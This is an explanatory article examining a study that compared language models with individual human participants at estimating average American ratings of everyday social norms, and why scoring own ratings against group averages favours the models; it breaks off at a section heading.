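# Comparing AI models with individual people and with group averages in tests of social understanding

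## The finding that models beat nearly everyone at judging social norms

Social norms are a society's shared ideas about how people should behave. Many concern small matters, such as whether it is all right to eat on a bus, shout in a park or read during a family dinner. Few of these rules are written down, and people mostly learn them from one another. Psychologists measure them by asking many people to rate how appropriate a behaviour is in a particular setting and averaging the ratings.

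Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. To test how much they learn about social norms in the process, researchers have asked a model to estimate the average rating of some behaviour and measured how far off its answer is. This error is hard to interpret on its own, because an average miss of 0.7 points on a ten-point scale could be good or bad. So some researchers also measure how far each person's ratings are from the average, and count how many people are further from it than the model.

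The clearest example is *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (August 2025), by Strimling, Karlsson and two colleagues at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to average American opinion about 555 everyday scenarios than any of 555 American participants did. Three later models each came closer than at least 96% of the participants.

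### Where the correct answers came from

The human ratings were already more than two years old. They match in every detail the ratings that Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova collected in January 2023 for a different purpose. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) was written to find out why Americans find some behaviours more acceptable than others, and whether opinion had shifted since 1974, when the psychologists Price and Bouffard published a similar survey of students. The researchers kept all 15 situations from the older survey, including a church, an elevator, a job interview, a date and one's own room. They also kept 14 of its 15 behaviours, dropping sleeping because sleepers are not conscious, and added others to make 37. The full list includes belching, flirting, taking a selfie and doing a jigsaw puzzle. Pairing every behaviour with every situation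 gives 37 × 15 = 555 scenarios, ranging from ordinary ones like talking in a bar to ones that are harder to picture, like playing cards in church.

The 555 participants came through Prolific, an online service that recruits people for research. The number of scenarios was also 555, which seems to be a coincidence, since the recruitment goal was 400. Half of the participants were women, 38% were over 40, 56% were liberals and 54% had a college education. Rating every scenario would have been too tiring, so each participant was randomly assigned ten behaviours and rated them in each of five random situations, for a total of 50 ratings. They rated "how appropriate it would be" to do each thing in class, on a bus and so on, in whole numbers from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

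One scenario was kissing at the movies. A participant who finds it slightly off might answer 4, and one who sees nothing wrong with it might answer 8. Each number is an *own rating*, a respondent's own judgment of the item. The *group average* is the mean of many people's own ratings of one item. For kissing at the movies, it was 4.57, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Strimling and colleagues used the 555 group averages as the correct answers. The *target panel* is the set of people whose own ratings make up the group average, so for any one scenario it consists of the few dozen participants who happened to be given it.

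An average of 4.57 could come from a panel in which everyone answered 4 or 5, or from one that split about evenly between 0 and 9. The standard deviation of people's ratings would be about 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Strimling and colleagues published standard errors instead, but multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of ratings gives the standard deviation. Their median standard error was 0.32, with about 40 ratings per scenario, which implies a typical standard deviation of 0.32 × √40, or about 2 points. (Fifty ratings from each of 555 people ought to give 50 per scenario, not 40, but that would raise the typical standard deviation only to about 2.3.) The smallest standard error, 0.04, implies that nearly everyone gave that scenario the same rating, while the largest, 0.53, implies a standard deviation of more than 3 points.

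So participants disagreed a good deal about a typical scenario, but their average rating was fairly precise. The average also depended little on who took part. When Eriksson and colleagues split the 2023 sample by gender, age, education or politics, the two halves' average ratings of the 37 behaviours correlated at 0.97 or higher. Each behaviour's rating was averaged over all situations, so these correlations don't show how closely the halves agreed about a single scenario, such as kissing at the movies.

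### What the participants and the models had to do

The models received a different question. For each scenario, Strimling and colleagues told the model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated it on the same scale, and to "estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give". They asked for up to two decimals and no explanation. They also included a hint about how to read the scenarios, with the example that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not writing on its surface. Each answer is an *estimate of the average*, meaning a respondent's estimate of how a stated group would rate an item on average.

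A language model generates text partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Strimling and colleagues therefore gave each model every scenario five times and used the mean of the five answers as the model's final estimate.

| | Participants | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How appropriate would this be? | What average rating would US respondents give? |
| Kind of answer | Own rating | Estimate of the average |
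| Format | Whole number from 0 to 9 | Number from 0 to 9 with up to two decimals |
| Answers per scenario | One | Five, then averaged |
| Scenarios answered | 50, drawn at random | All 555 |
| Correct answer | Group average | Group average |

Only the last row is the same for both.

### From single misses to a percentage

GPT-4.5's estimate for kissing at the movies was 7.41, 2.84 points above the group average of 4.57. Participants answered in whole numbers, so the closest possible answer was 5, which was off by 0.43. Those who answered from 2 to 7 were closer to the average than the model was, and those who answered 0, 1, 8 or 9 were further away.

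This is an unflattering example, because it is one of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 missed by the most. The comparison rests on averages over many scenarios. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between a respondent's answers and the group averages, ignoring sign, so that a miss upwards and a miss downwards do not cancel out:

- A participant's MAE = the sum of |own rating − group average| over that person's 50 scenarios, divided by 50.
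- A model's MAE = the sum of |estimate of the average − group average| over all scenarios, divided by 555.

The *share of people beaten* is then the percentage of participants whose MAE is larger than the model's.

Strimling and colleagues ran GPT-4.5 in May 2025. In August they repeated the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same prompt and human ratings. Since the models could use decimals and the participants could not, the team scored every model twice, once on its estimates as given and once after rounding them to whole numbers.

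| Model | MAE, decimals | MAE, whole numbers | People beaten, decimals | People beaten, whole numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's MAE of 0.68 is roughly twice the median standard error of the group averages, so it was not far from the limit of what these data can measure. Rounding the models' answers to whole numbers added 0.07 to 0.09 points to each model's error. After rounding, two of the 555 participants did better than GPT-4.5, and about 22 did better than Claude Sonnet 4. Using decimals therefore gave the models an advantage, but one far too small to explain the result.

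The paper's abstract mixes the two ways of scoring. Its figure for GPT-4.5, the 100th percentile, comes from the estimates with decimals, while its figures for the other three models (98.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97.8% for GPT-5 and 96.0% for Claude Sonnet 4) come from the rounded ones. This makes GPT-4.5's lead look larger than it was. When both are scored the same way, GPT-4.5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by half a percentage point with decimals and 0.9 points with whole numbers. The ranking also depends on the choice of measure. GPT-5's estimates had a larger MAE than GPT-4.5's but correlated more closely with the group averages.

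Chance could also have affected the percentages, because each participant's MAE covers 50 scenarios and each model's covers 555. A participant who drew many contentious scenarios could look worse than the model through bad luck. Strimling and colleagues checked this by recomputing each model's MAE on exactly the scenarios each participant had rated. The results were virtually identical for GPT-4.5 and the pattern held for the other three models, so differences in the scenarios drawn do not explain the models' advantage either.

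All four models are now out of date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025, and its *Deprecations* page lists December 11, 2026 as the removal date for older versions of GPT-5. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on June 15, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, and Google has released later versions of Gemini. The percentages therefore describe the models of 2025. However, a 2026 follow-up on American norms by the same four researchers again found models more accurate than most participants, as Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling note in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026).

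### One score for two different tasks

Strimling and colleagues took these numbers as evidence that a sophisticated model of social norms can emerge from text alone, which counts against strong versions of the theory that social understanding requires a body and first-hand experience of social life.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, praised the paper and found it striking that the models won even though, in his view, the game was "rigged in favor of humans", because the correct answers are by definition what humans typically say.

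Haggstrom has a point about the answer key. The participants created it themselves, and each person's own rating even counts towards the group averages used to score that person. But he mistakenly describes both humans and models as rating how appropriate the activities are. The participants rated the activities, and only the models were told to estimate the participants' average rating, which was the number used to score both.

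This mistake is easy to make because some of the paper's wording suggests that the human participants were also making predictions. In the abstract, Strimling and colleagues write that GPT-4.5's accuracy "in predicting the collective judgment" exceeds that of every human participant, and in the methods section they describe their prompt as designed to present "the exact task given to human participants". Elsewhere they are clear about the difference. In a separate note on method, they acknowledge that the two tasks "are not identical", but defend the comparison on the ground that a rating of appropriateness is largely a report of what a person takes the shared norm to be. They also list as a limitation that people made a subjective judgment while the models made an explicit prediction, and they suggest that future research give both the same prediction task.

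Participants and models earned their MAEs in different ways. Suppose a participant sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies but knows that many Americans dislike it. Asked for her own view, she answers 9. Her answer is honest and follows the instructions, but it counts as an error of 4.43 points. If she had been asked what the average American would say, she might have answered 5 and missed by 0.43. We can't tell how often something like this happened, because participants gave only their own views.

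## Why one person's rating usually lies further from the average than an estimate does

Suppose five people rate how appropriate it is to eat on a bus, and they answer 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8. The group average is 6. Their answers lie 3, 1, 0, 2 and 2 points from it, a mean distance of 1.6. Someone else, asked to estimate the average, says 6.5. That estimate is half a point too high, but it is closer to the average than four of the five ratings.

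The one rater who does better happens to hold an opinion equal to the average, and he may have no idea what the others think. The rater who answered 3 has an error of 3 even if she could have predicted the average exactly. She could reduce her error only by misreporting her own view.

The more the raters disagree, the further their ratings lie, on average, from the group's mean. If all five had answered 6, none of them would have had any error, and the estimate of 6.5 would have been the furthest from the mean.

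### One rating against one estimate

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) worked out the general case and ran an experiment on how people and models judge toxic comments. They wanted to find the cheapest good way to learn what a group thinks of an item on average. A researcher who can collect only one answer can ask a member of the group for their own rating, or ask a person or a model to estimate the group's average.

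Call the group average m, and let Y be the own rating of a randomly chosen member. The *spread*, σ, is the standard deviation of people's own ratings of one item. The expected squared error of a single own rating is then

E[(Y − m)²] = σ²

which is just the definition of variance. For the five raters it is (9 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.6, and the spread is the square root of that, about 1.9.

An estimate can go wrong in two ways. It can have a *bias*, b, which is a consistent error in one direction, and it can have a *variance*, v, which measures the scatter between one answer and the next. So an estimate equals m + b + e, where e is a random part that averages zero. Its squared error is (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². The middle term averages zero and the last one averages v, which leaves b² + v. One estimate therefore has a smaller expected squared error than one own rating whenever

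b² + v < σ²

The left side of this inequality depends on how well the estimator knows the group, and the right side depends on how much the group's members differ. Neither side measures what the rater knows. If every rater knew the others' opinions perfectly, the right side would stay the same unless that knowledge changed their own opinions.

The effect is clearest for yes-or-no judgments, which Amin and colleagues code as 1 and 0. If half of a group finds a comment toxic, the average is 0.5 and every vote is 0.5 away from it. An estimate of 70% is only 0.2 away, closer than any group member's vote.

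(There is a small wrinkle in their notation. The appendix defines the right-hand side as the variance between the average opinions of subcommunities, which leaves out disagreement within each subcommunity. A single rating's error includes both, so the full variance is the right quantity. It is at least as large, which makes the condition easier for the estimate to meet.)

The inequality compares expected squared errors, and an estimate can do better on that measure while still lying further from the average than most people's ratings. Suppose nine people answer 9 and one answers 0. The average is 8.1, and the variance, which is the expected squared error of one person's rating, is 7.3. An estimate of 6.6 has a squared error of only 2.25, but it is 1.5 points from the average, while nine of the ten ratings are only 0.9 points away. When opinions are spread more evenly around the middle, comparing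 squared errors usually gives the same result as counting how many people the estimate beats.

### How far off a typical participant should be

The standard errors in the norms study imply that ratings typically have a standard deviation of about 2.0. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, their mean absolute distance from the average is about 0.8 (√(2/π)) times the standard deviation, so a typical participant's MAE should be about 1.6. Strimling and colleagues did not calculate this figure.

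That spread is based on the reported 40 ratings per scenario. This figure may date from the planning stage, because the 400 participants Eriksson and colleagues set out to recruit would have given 36 ratings per scenario, which is closer to 40 than the 50 expected from the final sample. Using 36 or 50 instead wouldn't change the prediction much.

| Ratings per scenario | Implied spread | Predicted typical MAE |
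| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.5's MAE was 0.68. If its errors were also roughly normal, its mean squared error would be about 0.7, far below the variance of about 4 in people's ratings. An estimator could be off by an average of 1.6 points on the nine-point scale and still do as well as a typical participant.

Missing the group average by 1.6 points doesn't take much skill. Someone could ignore the situation and always give the behaviour's average over all 15 situations, which Eriksson and colleagues published. For kissing at the movies, this person would say 4.43, the overall average for kissing, and miss by 0.14. Participants could not come that close because they gave whole-number ratings. For reading in class, this person would say 5.28 when the group average was 7.89, and miss by 2.61.

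Strimling and colleagues list the group averages for the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst. On those ten, the person who ignores the situation would be off by 1.3 points on average, less than the 1.6 predicted for a typical participant. These ten scenarios are not a fair sample of the 555, and few people know the behaviour averages to two decimals. But the example gives some idea of how crude an estimate can be and still fall closer to the group average than a typical person's own rating.

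As Haggstrom points out, the answer key favours humans. It guarantees that they are right *on average*, but it doesn't bring any particular person close to the answer. Counting each person's own rating in the average helped participants only slightly. With 40 ratings per scenario, it moves the average one fortieth of the way towards each rater, so someone who would otherwise be 1.6 points off ends up about 0.04 points closer.

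### Why nearly everyone loses at once

This explains why a model might beat a typical participant, but not why it would beat 96% or more of them. That also depends on the number of scenarios.

On any one scenario, many participants will rate close to the average by chance, as the third of the five raters did. Over 50 scenarios, chance has much less effect on a participant's mean distance from the average. Suppose that all participants know the norms equally well, use the scale in the same way and differ from the average at random. With a spread of 2.0, the distance between one rating and the average has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. A participant's MAE is the mean of 50 such distances. If the distances are independent, it has a standard deviation of 1.2 / √50, or about 0.17, so about 95% of participants would have an MAE between 1.26 and 1.94.

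An estimator with an MAE of 1.2 would have an error a quarter smaller than a typical participant's and nearly twice as large as GPT-4.5's. Since 1.2 is more than two standard deviations below 1.6, it would beat about 99% of the participants. An estimator with an MAE of 0.7 would beat practically all of them. Both shares are close to the maximum, so the share of people beaten hardly distinguishes the good estimator from the mediocre one.

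The same arithmetic means that a longer questionnaire can raise the share of people beaten without any improvement in the model. Let d be the average amount by which a person's error on an item exceeds the model's, let s be the standard deviation of that difference from item to item, and let n be the number of items. If everyone has the same d and s, and the items are independent, then

share of people beaten ≈ Φ(d√n / s)

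where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Take a modest average gap of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5:

| Items per person | Standard deviation of a person's mean gap | Share of people beaten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.47 | 74% |
| 50 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 200 | 0.11 | over 99% |

The model and the people are the same in every row, but a reader who saw only the last column might think the third model was much better than the first. A percentage like this means little without the number of items and the average gap in points.

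### What the simple calculation leaves out

Real participants differ in their attitudes, and one attitude can affect a person's ratings of several scenarios. In the norms survey, each person rated each of ten behaviours in five situations, so someone who dislikes dogs indoors may have been far from the average on several scenarios for the same reason. Chance errors cancel out less when the 50 ratings are related. If a person's errors on the five scenarios with the same behaviour correlated at 0.3, for instance, the standard deviation would grow from 0.17 to about 0.25.

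People also have different habits in using a scale. Some readily choose 0 or 9, and others rarely leave the middle. On contentious scenarios, where the average is near the middle, people who stay there score better without knowing any more about norms. Answering more items doesn't average out these habits. If people's long-run errors in the table above differed with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the share beaten would be about 85% with 50 items and 91% with 200, and it would never rise above 93%.

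When a behaviour's average is near one end of the scale, most ratings cluster at that end and a few trail towards the other. This usually makes the typical distance from the average smaller than 0.8 times the spread. Fighting, for example, averaged 0.71 across all situations on a scale that starts at 0.

When nearly everyone agrees, individual raters have the advantage over a model. Suppose 37 of 40 people give a scenario a 9 and the other three give it an 8. The average is 8.925 and the standard error is 0.04, the smallest in the norms data. A model that estimates 8.5 correctly judges the behaviour acceptable, but its estimate is 0.425 from the average, while the 37 people who answered 9 are only 0.075 away.

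We can check the prediction against the actual participants using the histogram of the 555 MAEs that Strimling and colleagues published. The percentages they give for the models provide precise figures for its lower end. A model with an MAE of 0.95 beat 96.0% of participants, so the other 4.0% had an MAE of 0.95 or less. Likewise, 2.0% had an MAE of 0.87 or less, 0.9% had one of 0.81 or less, and none had one of 0.68 or less.

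About 22 of the 555 people had an MAE of 0.95 or lower, far more than the simple calculation predicts. With a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.17, an MAE of 0.95 would be nearly four standard deviations below the mean, and the expected number of people scoring that low would be close to zero. If the mean really is 1.6, the standard deviation has to be about 0.35 to produce roughly the right number of very accurate people. A mean of 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.23 fits the published points even better, and scenarios with strong agreement could well have lowered the mean that far. The number of very accurate people is therefore not enough to determine the mean.

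On either reading, participants differed from one another by more than luck over 50 independent items would produce. Either some were reliably closer to the average than others, or the related scenarios made it look that way. The estimator with an MAE of 1.2 would then still beat most real participants, but something like 74% to 87% of them rather than the 99% given by the simple calculation. The four models' advantage does not depend on this overestimate, because almost no participants had MAEs as low as theirs, which were between 0.68 and 0.87.

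### When the advantage disappears

The inequality depends on the model's own error, so a bad enough model should do worse than people's own ratings, and this has happened in one test. The test used survey data from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations on a six-point scale, with each person rating a random subset of about 30 scenarios on average. In their 2026 study of cultural variation, Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings, coded from −2.5 to 2.5, and counted how many of its respondents were further off than the model. They scored each respondent against the *other* respondents' average, which removes the small advantage described above.

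| Model | MAE | Average signed error | Mean share of people beaten | Lowest and highest society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.19 | 82% | 17% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | −0.44 | 58% | 4% and 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | −0.32 | 55% | 5% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | −0.64 | 46% | 2% and 92% |

GPT-5 beat 99% of the American participants in the earlier study. In this study, it beat 55% of respondents in the average society, and only 5% in one society.

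The people do not seem to have become much more accurate. An MAE of 0.87 was lower than slightly more than half of theirs, and an MAE of 0.93 was lower than slightly less than half, so the median respondent's MAE was very roughly 0.9. That is 18% of the scale's width, the same percentage as the 1.6 points predicted for the Americans on their scale. But GPT-5's error rose from 9% of the scale's width to 17%. Unfamiliar cultures can explain only part of this increase, because its error was still 16% of the width in the Western societies. In the average society, its estimates varied 1.58 times as much from scenario to scenario as the group averages did, so it tended to rate acceptable behaviour as too acceptable and unacceptable behaviour as too unacceptable.

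These results also show that, in the middle of the human distribution, a small difference in MAE can greatly change the share of people a model beats. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 differ by 0.25 points in MAE and by 36 percentage points in the share of people they beat. Among the American participants, GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by 0.19 points in MAE but by only two percentage points in that share. The scales differ in width, which makes the comparison rough, but not by enough to explain such a large contrast.

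Much of GPT-5.4's error was bias. On average, it rated behaviour as 0.64 points less acceptable than respondents did. When Eriksson and colleagues subtracted each society's average signed error, GPT-5.4's MAE in the Western societies fell from 0.93 to 0.66, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 0.64 to 0.59. Claude Opus 4.6 beat 82% of respondents and GPT-5.4 beat 46%, but the researchers warn against ranking the models on these shares because they ran with different reasoning settings. Another reason for caution is that, within the average society, both models' estimates correlated with the group averages at 0.83, so they were about equally good at telling which behaviours people find more acceptable than others.

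## Giving one's own view and estimating what others think

So far, we have treated a person's own rating as a fact about that person. Strimling and colleagues argue that people giving their own rating mostly report the norm they perceive. If so, it is fair to score the rating as an estimate of that norm. Whether the argument is right depends on how much people's own views differ from what they believe others think.

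### Three questions about a phone call

Suppose a researcher asks a bus passenger three questions about talking on the phone on a bus, all on the scale from 0 to 9:

- *How appropriate is it?* She sees nothing wrong with it and answers 8.
- *What would people's average answer be?* She knows that many people find it annoying and says 5.
- *What would people guess the average to be?* She has noticed that other passengers whisper into their phones and apologise to their neighbours, so she thinks they expect more disapproval than there is. She says 3.

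These answers are consistent. The 8 is her own rating, the 5 is her estimate of the average, and the 3 is what she thinks people believe about each other. She might well keep her voice down because of the 3, even though she thinks the other passengers mind less than that. The norms survey collected only people's own ratings, like her 8, while the models gave only estimates of the average, like her 5.

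### What each answer takes

To give her own rating, a participant has to picture the scene, decide what she thinks of it and choose a number. Picturing the scene can be the harder part. "Reading in church" might mean following a hymn book or reading a novel. Participants gave it an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated the average at 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants thought of hymns, prayers and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private activity that disturbs the service. A participant may also consider other people's opinions, but the question doesn't require it.

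Estimating the average takes more steps than giving one's own view. The estimator has to guess how other people will picture the scene, then call some of those people to mind. The people she remembers are a poor sample, with too many friends and too many people who voice their opinions loudly. Her own reaction is the easiest to recall, so she also has to correct for it. Then she has to combine the opinions into an average. If 60% of people would answer 8 and 40% would answer 1, the average is 5.2, so someone who knows the majority's view and reports it will miss by 2.8 points.

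A respondent also has to express the estimate as a number on the scale, which can introduce further errors. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, such as 4.25, 6.75 and 7.85.

(These are the demands of the task. A person who has seen a poll could skip most of the steps, and nobody knows whether a model does anything like them.)

Strimling and colleagues call the model's task "meta-cognitive", but strictly speaking, metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging how sure one is of a memory. Estimating what Americans think of phone calls means inferring what other people think. A model could do this well and still judge its own reasoning poorly. The norms test did not examine how well the model judges its own reasoning.

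### The defence and its sources

The defence has three steps:

1. A rating of appropriateness reports a shared norm, as the person perceives it, more than a personal preference.
2. Each rating is therefore an estimate of that norm.
3. So the distance between a rating and the group average measures how accurate the person is.

The survey's wording makes the first step somewhat plausible. "Appropriate" usually refers to a public standard, so someone who enjoys belching can still call it inappropriate at a job interview. Strimling and colleagues also cite social psychology research, and two of their sources matter most.

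Zou, Tam and Morris (2009) argue in *Culture as Common Sense* that culture influences people largely through what they believe their society thinks. They reanalysed a survey of 235 American and 270 Polish students. The students said how common 13 behaviours were in their country, such as consulting one's family before an important decision, and how good or bad they personally thought each one was. They also said how likely they would be to answer a soft drink company's survey. Half of them considered this request both if all their fellow students had agreed to it and if none had.

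Polish students saw their society as more collectivist than American students saw theirs (3.56 against 3.16 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups' personal values did not differ reliably. In both countries, students who saw their society as more collectivist were also more swayed by what their fellow students did, with a correlation of 0.24 in the United States and 0.32 in Poland. The correlation between personal values and being swayed was only 0.08 in the United States and 0.10 in Poland.

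This is good evidence that beliefs about other people's views affect judgments, but it doesn't show that a person's own view *is* a belief about other people's views. Zou and colleagues could get their result only because the students answered the two kinds of question differently. They call perceived consensus "a distinct construct" and cite several studies in which people's personal views did not correlate highly with their perceptions of the national view. Rating a behaviour as good or bad also seems closer to rating its appropriateness than to saying how common it is. In these data, the good-or-bad ratings were the ones that barely predicted the students' responses to their peers.

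The other source is a 1987 paper by the psychologists Miller and McFarland. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of research on how groups misjudge themselves, describes the finding. Participants who found an assignment confusing did not ask the experimenter for help because they were afraid of embarrassing themselves, but they assumed that the others kept quiet because they understood it. Strimling and colleagues cite this line of research as showing that people consistently try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgments. These participants inferred wrongly, but they kept the inference separate from their own experience, since each knew that he or she was confused and believed that the others were not. If their own reports had followed the perceived consensus, they would have called the assignment clear.

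### How far people's views and estimates differ

People tend to overestimate how similar others are to them. The *false consensus effect* is that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice think it is. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), the psychologists Ross, Greene and House reported four studies of it. In one, 320 Stanford students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. They estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, and then said what they would do themselves. In another, the researchers asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board, which read "Repent" for half of them.

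| Choice | Share who made it | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by those who did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let a supermarket use a filmed comment in an advertisement | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Wear the "Repent" board | 50% | 64% | 23% |

In each row, people who made the choice thought it was more common than those who didn't. This gives the defence some support, because a person's own view helps predict her estimate of what others think. But her view and her estimate are far from identical. If everyone had assumed that all their peers would choose as they did, the two estimates in each row would be 100 percentage points apart. They were 18 points apart for the advertisement and 40 for the "Repent" board. The students who would have refused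 to appear in the advertisement estimated, on average, that 57% of their peers would agree to it, so they typically expected to be in the minority.

The students also made another kind of error about the speeding fine. Only 46% of them would have paid it, but both groups' average estimates were higher. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when a group systematically misjudges its own members' attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* explains that false consensus is a correlation between people's own positions and their estimates, while pluralistic ignorance is a gap between the average estimate and the true average. A group can show both at once, as the students did.

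The classic example of pluralistic ignorance comes from a survey of college students that the psychologist Daniel Katz conducted around 1930. Most white fraternity members said privately that they did not object to admitting racial minorities, but they believed that most other members did, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) asked 143 first-year students at Princeton how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average Princeton student was. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76.

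The students' answers also varied much more when they described themselves than when they estimated the average student's comfort. Combining the figures for men and women gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 for their own comfort and 1.6 for their estimates. We can apply the inequality from the previous section, treating the students' average answer about themselves as the correct answer. The estimates have a bias of 0.78, so their expected squared error is 0.78² + 1.6², or about 3.2. For the students' answers about themselves, it is 2.7², or about 7.3.

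So a typical student would have come much closer to the average by estimating it than by describing her own feelings, *even though the students as a group had the average wrong*. The same people, with the same knowledge, would have had less than half the squared error if the researchers had scored their answers to the other question. (The comparison is a little rough, because the average Princeton student includes older students, whom Schroeder and Prentice did not ask.)

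This is some evidence against the second step of the defence, because if the students had answered the question about themselves by estimating the average, the two sets of answers should have had about the same mean and spread. However, "comfortable" refers to a private feeling, while "appropriate" suggests a public standard, so the difference may be smaller in the norms survey.

### Paying people to match others' ratings

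Economists have studied ratings of appropriateness more directly. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber introduced a way of measuring norms that gives people a financial reason to set their own preferences aside. They recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan to rate the possible moves in a *dictator game*, in which one player has $10 and decides how much to give to another. The four possible ratings ranged from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the experimenter picked one move at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session.

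The raters agreed strongly about some moves. Of them, 82% rated giving nothing "very inappropriate", and 83% rated giving half "very appropriate". Their ratings also depended on how a split came about. When the first player started with $10 and gave away $2, the most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate". When both players started with $5 and the first took $3, the most common rating was "very inappropriate", although the players ended up with $8 and $2 in both cases.

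The payment turns the rating into a kind of estimate of how others would rate. Someone who thinks giving away $7 is the generous thing to do, but is sure that most people favour an equal split, earns more by rating the moves as most people would. Krupka and Weber evidently thought that people might report their own preferences without this incentive, a possibility that gets little weight in the defence.

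One worry about the method was that people who only want to match each other might coordinate on something other than the norm. *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 people and found the method robust, especially where expectations about proper behaviour were clear. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the method with 2,658 British and American participants to compare people who divide money themselves with language models that do it for them.

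But this method rewards raters for matching the most common rating, whereas the models had to estimate the average, and the two can be far apart. When Krupka and Weber's raters considered giving away all $10, 43% called it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.18, but someone trying to match the most common rating should answer 1, which is 0.82 higher.

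Everyone else in the session is also trying to match, so the winning answer is the one participants *expect each other to give*. For the bus passenger, that is closer to her 3 than to her 5. If a group misjudges its own opinions, paying its members to match each other could reward them for repeating that mistake.

### The best evidence for the defence

If people's ratings of appropriateness are already estimates of the norm, paying them to match others should make little difference. König-Kersting (2021) tested this in *On the Robustness of Social Norm Elicitation* with 1,228 Americans recruited online. One group rated the moves in the dictator game and could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer. Two other groups were offered no bonus. One gave their own view, and the other said how they thought most people would rate the moves. The average ratings were practically identical across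 the three groups, and none of the differences between the paid and unpaid versions was statistically significant.

This supports the first step of the defence better than the studies Strimling and colleagues cite. When people rate appropriateness, the average of their own views can be the same as the average of their estimates of others' views.

The second step, however, is about individuals. The five people in the previous section gave eating on a bus an average rating of 6, but their individual ratings were typically 1.6 points away from that average. If all five had instead estimated the average perfectly, each would have answered 6, so the average would be the same but no answer would differ from it. König-Kersting gave each version to different people, so the experiment can't show whether any one person would have given the same answer to both questions.

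The participants may also not have read the instructions carefully. In the first of two experiments, only 52% could say afterwards whether they had been asked for their own belief or most people's, when guessing would have produced about 50%. The average ratings ranged only from −0.10 to 0.56, while other studies typically report about −0.80 to 0.90, and careless answers would narrow the range in this way. When König-Kersting made participants answer questions about the task before they started, 69% remembered it correctly, and the results did not change significantly. The results also held among participants who had understood how their payment worked. Carelessness may therefore not explain the similarity, but a cleaner test would ask the same people both questions.

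### What distance from the average measures

Strimling and colleagues do not claim that personal preference plays no part in a rating, only that the perceived norm matters more. We can write this down as a simple model. Let p be the norm as a person perceives it, q her private view, and w the weight that she gives to the perceived norm, between 0 and 1. Her rating is then wp + (1 − w)q. If m is the group average, her distance from it is the size of

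rating − m = (p − m) + (1 − w)(q − p)

The first part is her misperception of the norm, and the second comes from her private view. In the earlier example, a participant privately gives kissing at the movies a 9 but thinks the norm is 5, when the group average is 4.57. If she gives the two equal weight, she answers 7 and misses the average by 2.43 points. Only 0.43 of that comes from misjudging the norm, and the other 2 points come from her private view.

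The third step of the defence works only if w is close to 1. The norms survey can't show whether it is, because each participant gave only one number per scenario. If w were 1, the survey would imply that ordinary Americans misjudge their own society's norms by about a point and a half on a typical scenario, which is possible but would be surprising.

The group average would also mean something different if participants reported what they took the norm to be. It would be an average of perceptions, so a shared mistake about what others think would become part of the correct answer. A model that estimated this average well would have learned what Americans believe the norm to be, which could differ from what they privately think.

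The models were asked the harder question, because an estimate of the average can easily be wrong, while a participant who gives her honest opinion can't be wrong about it. But only the models were asked for the number used in the scoring.

### Asking a model for its own rating

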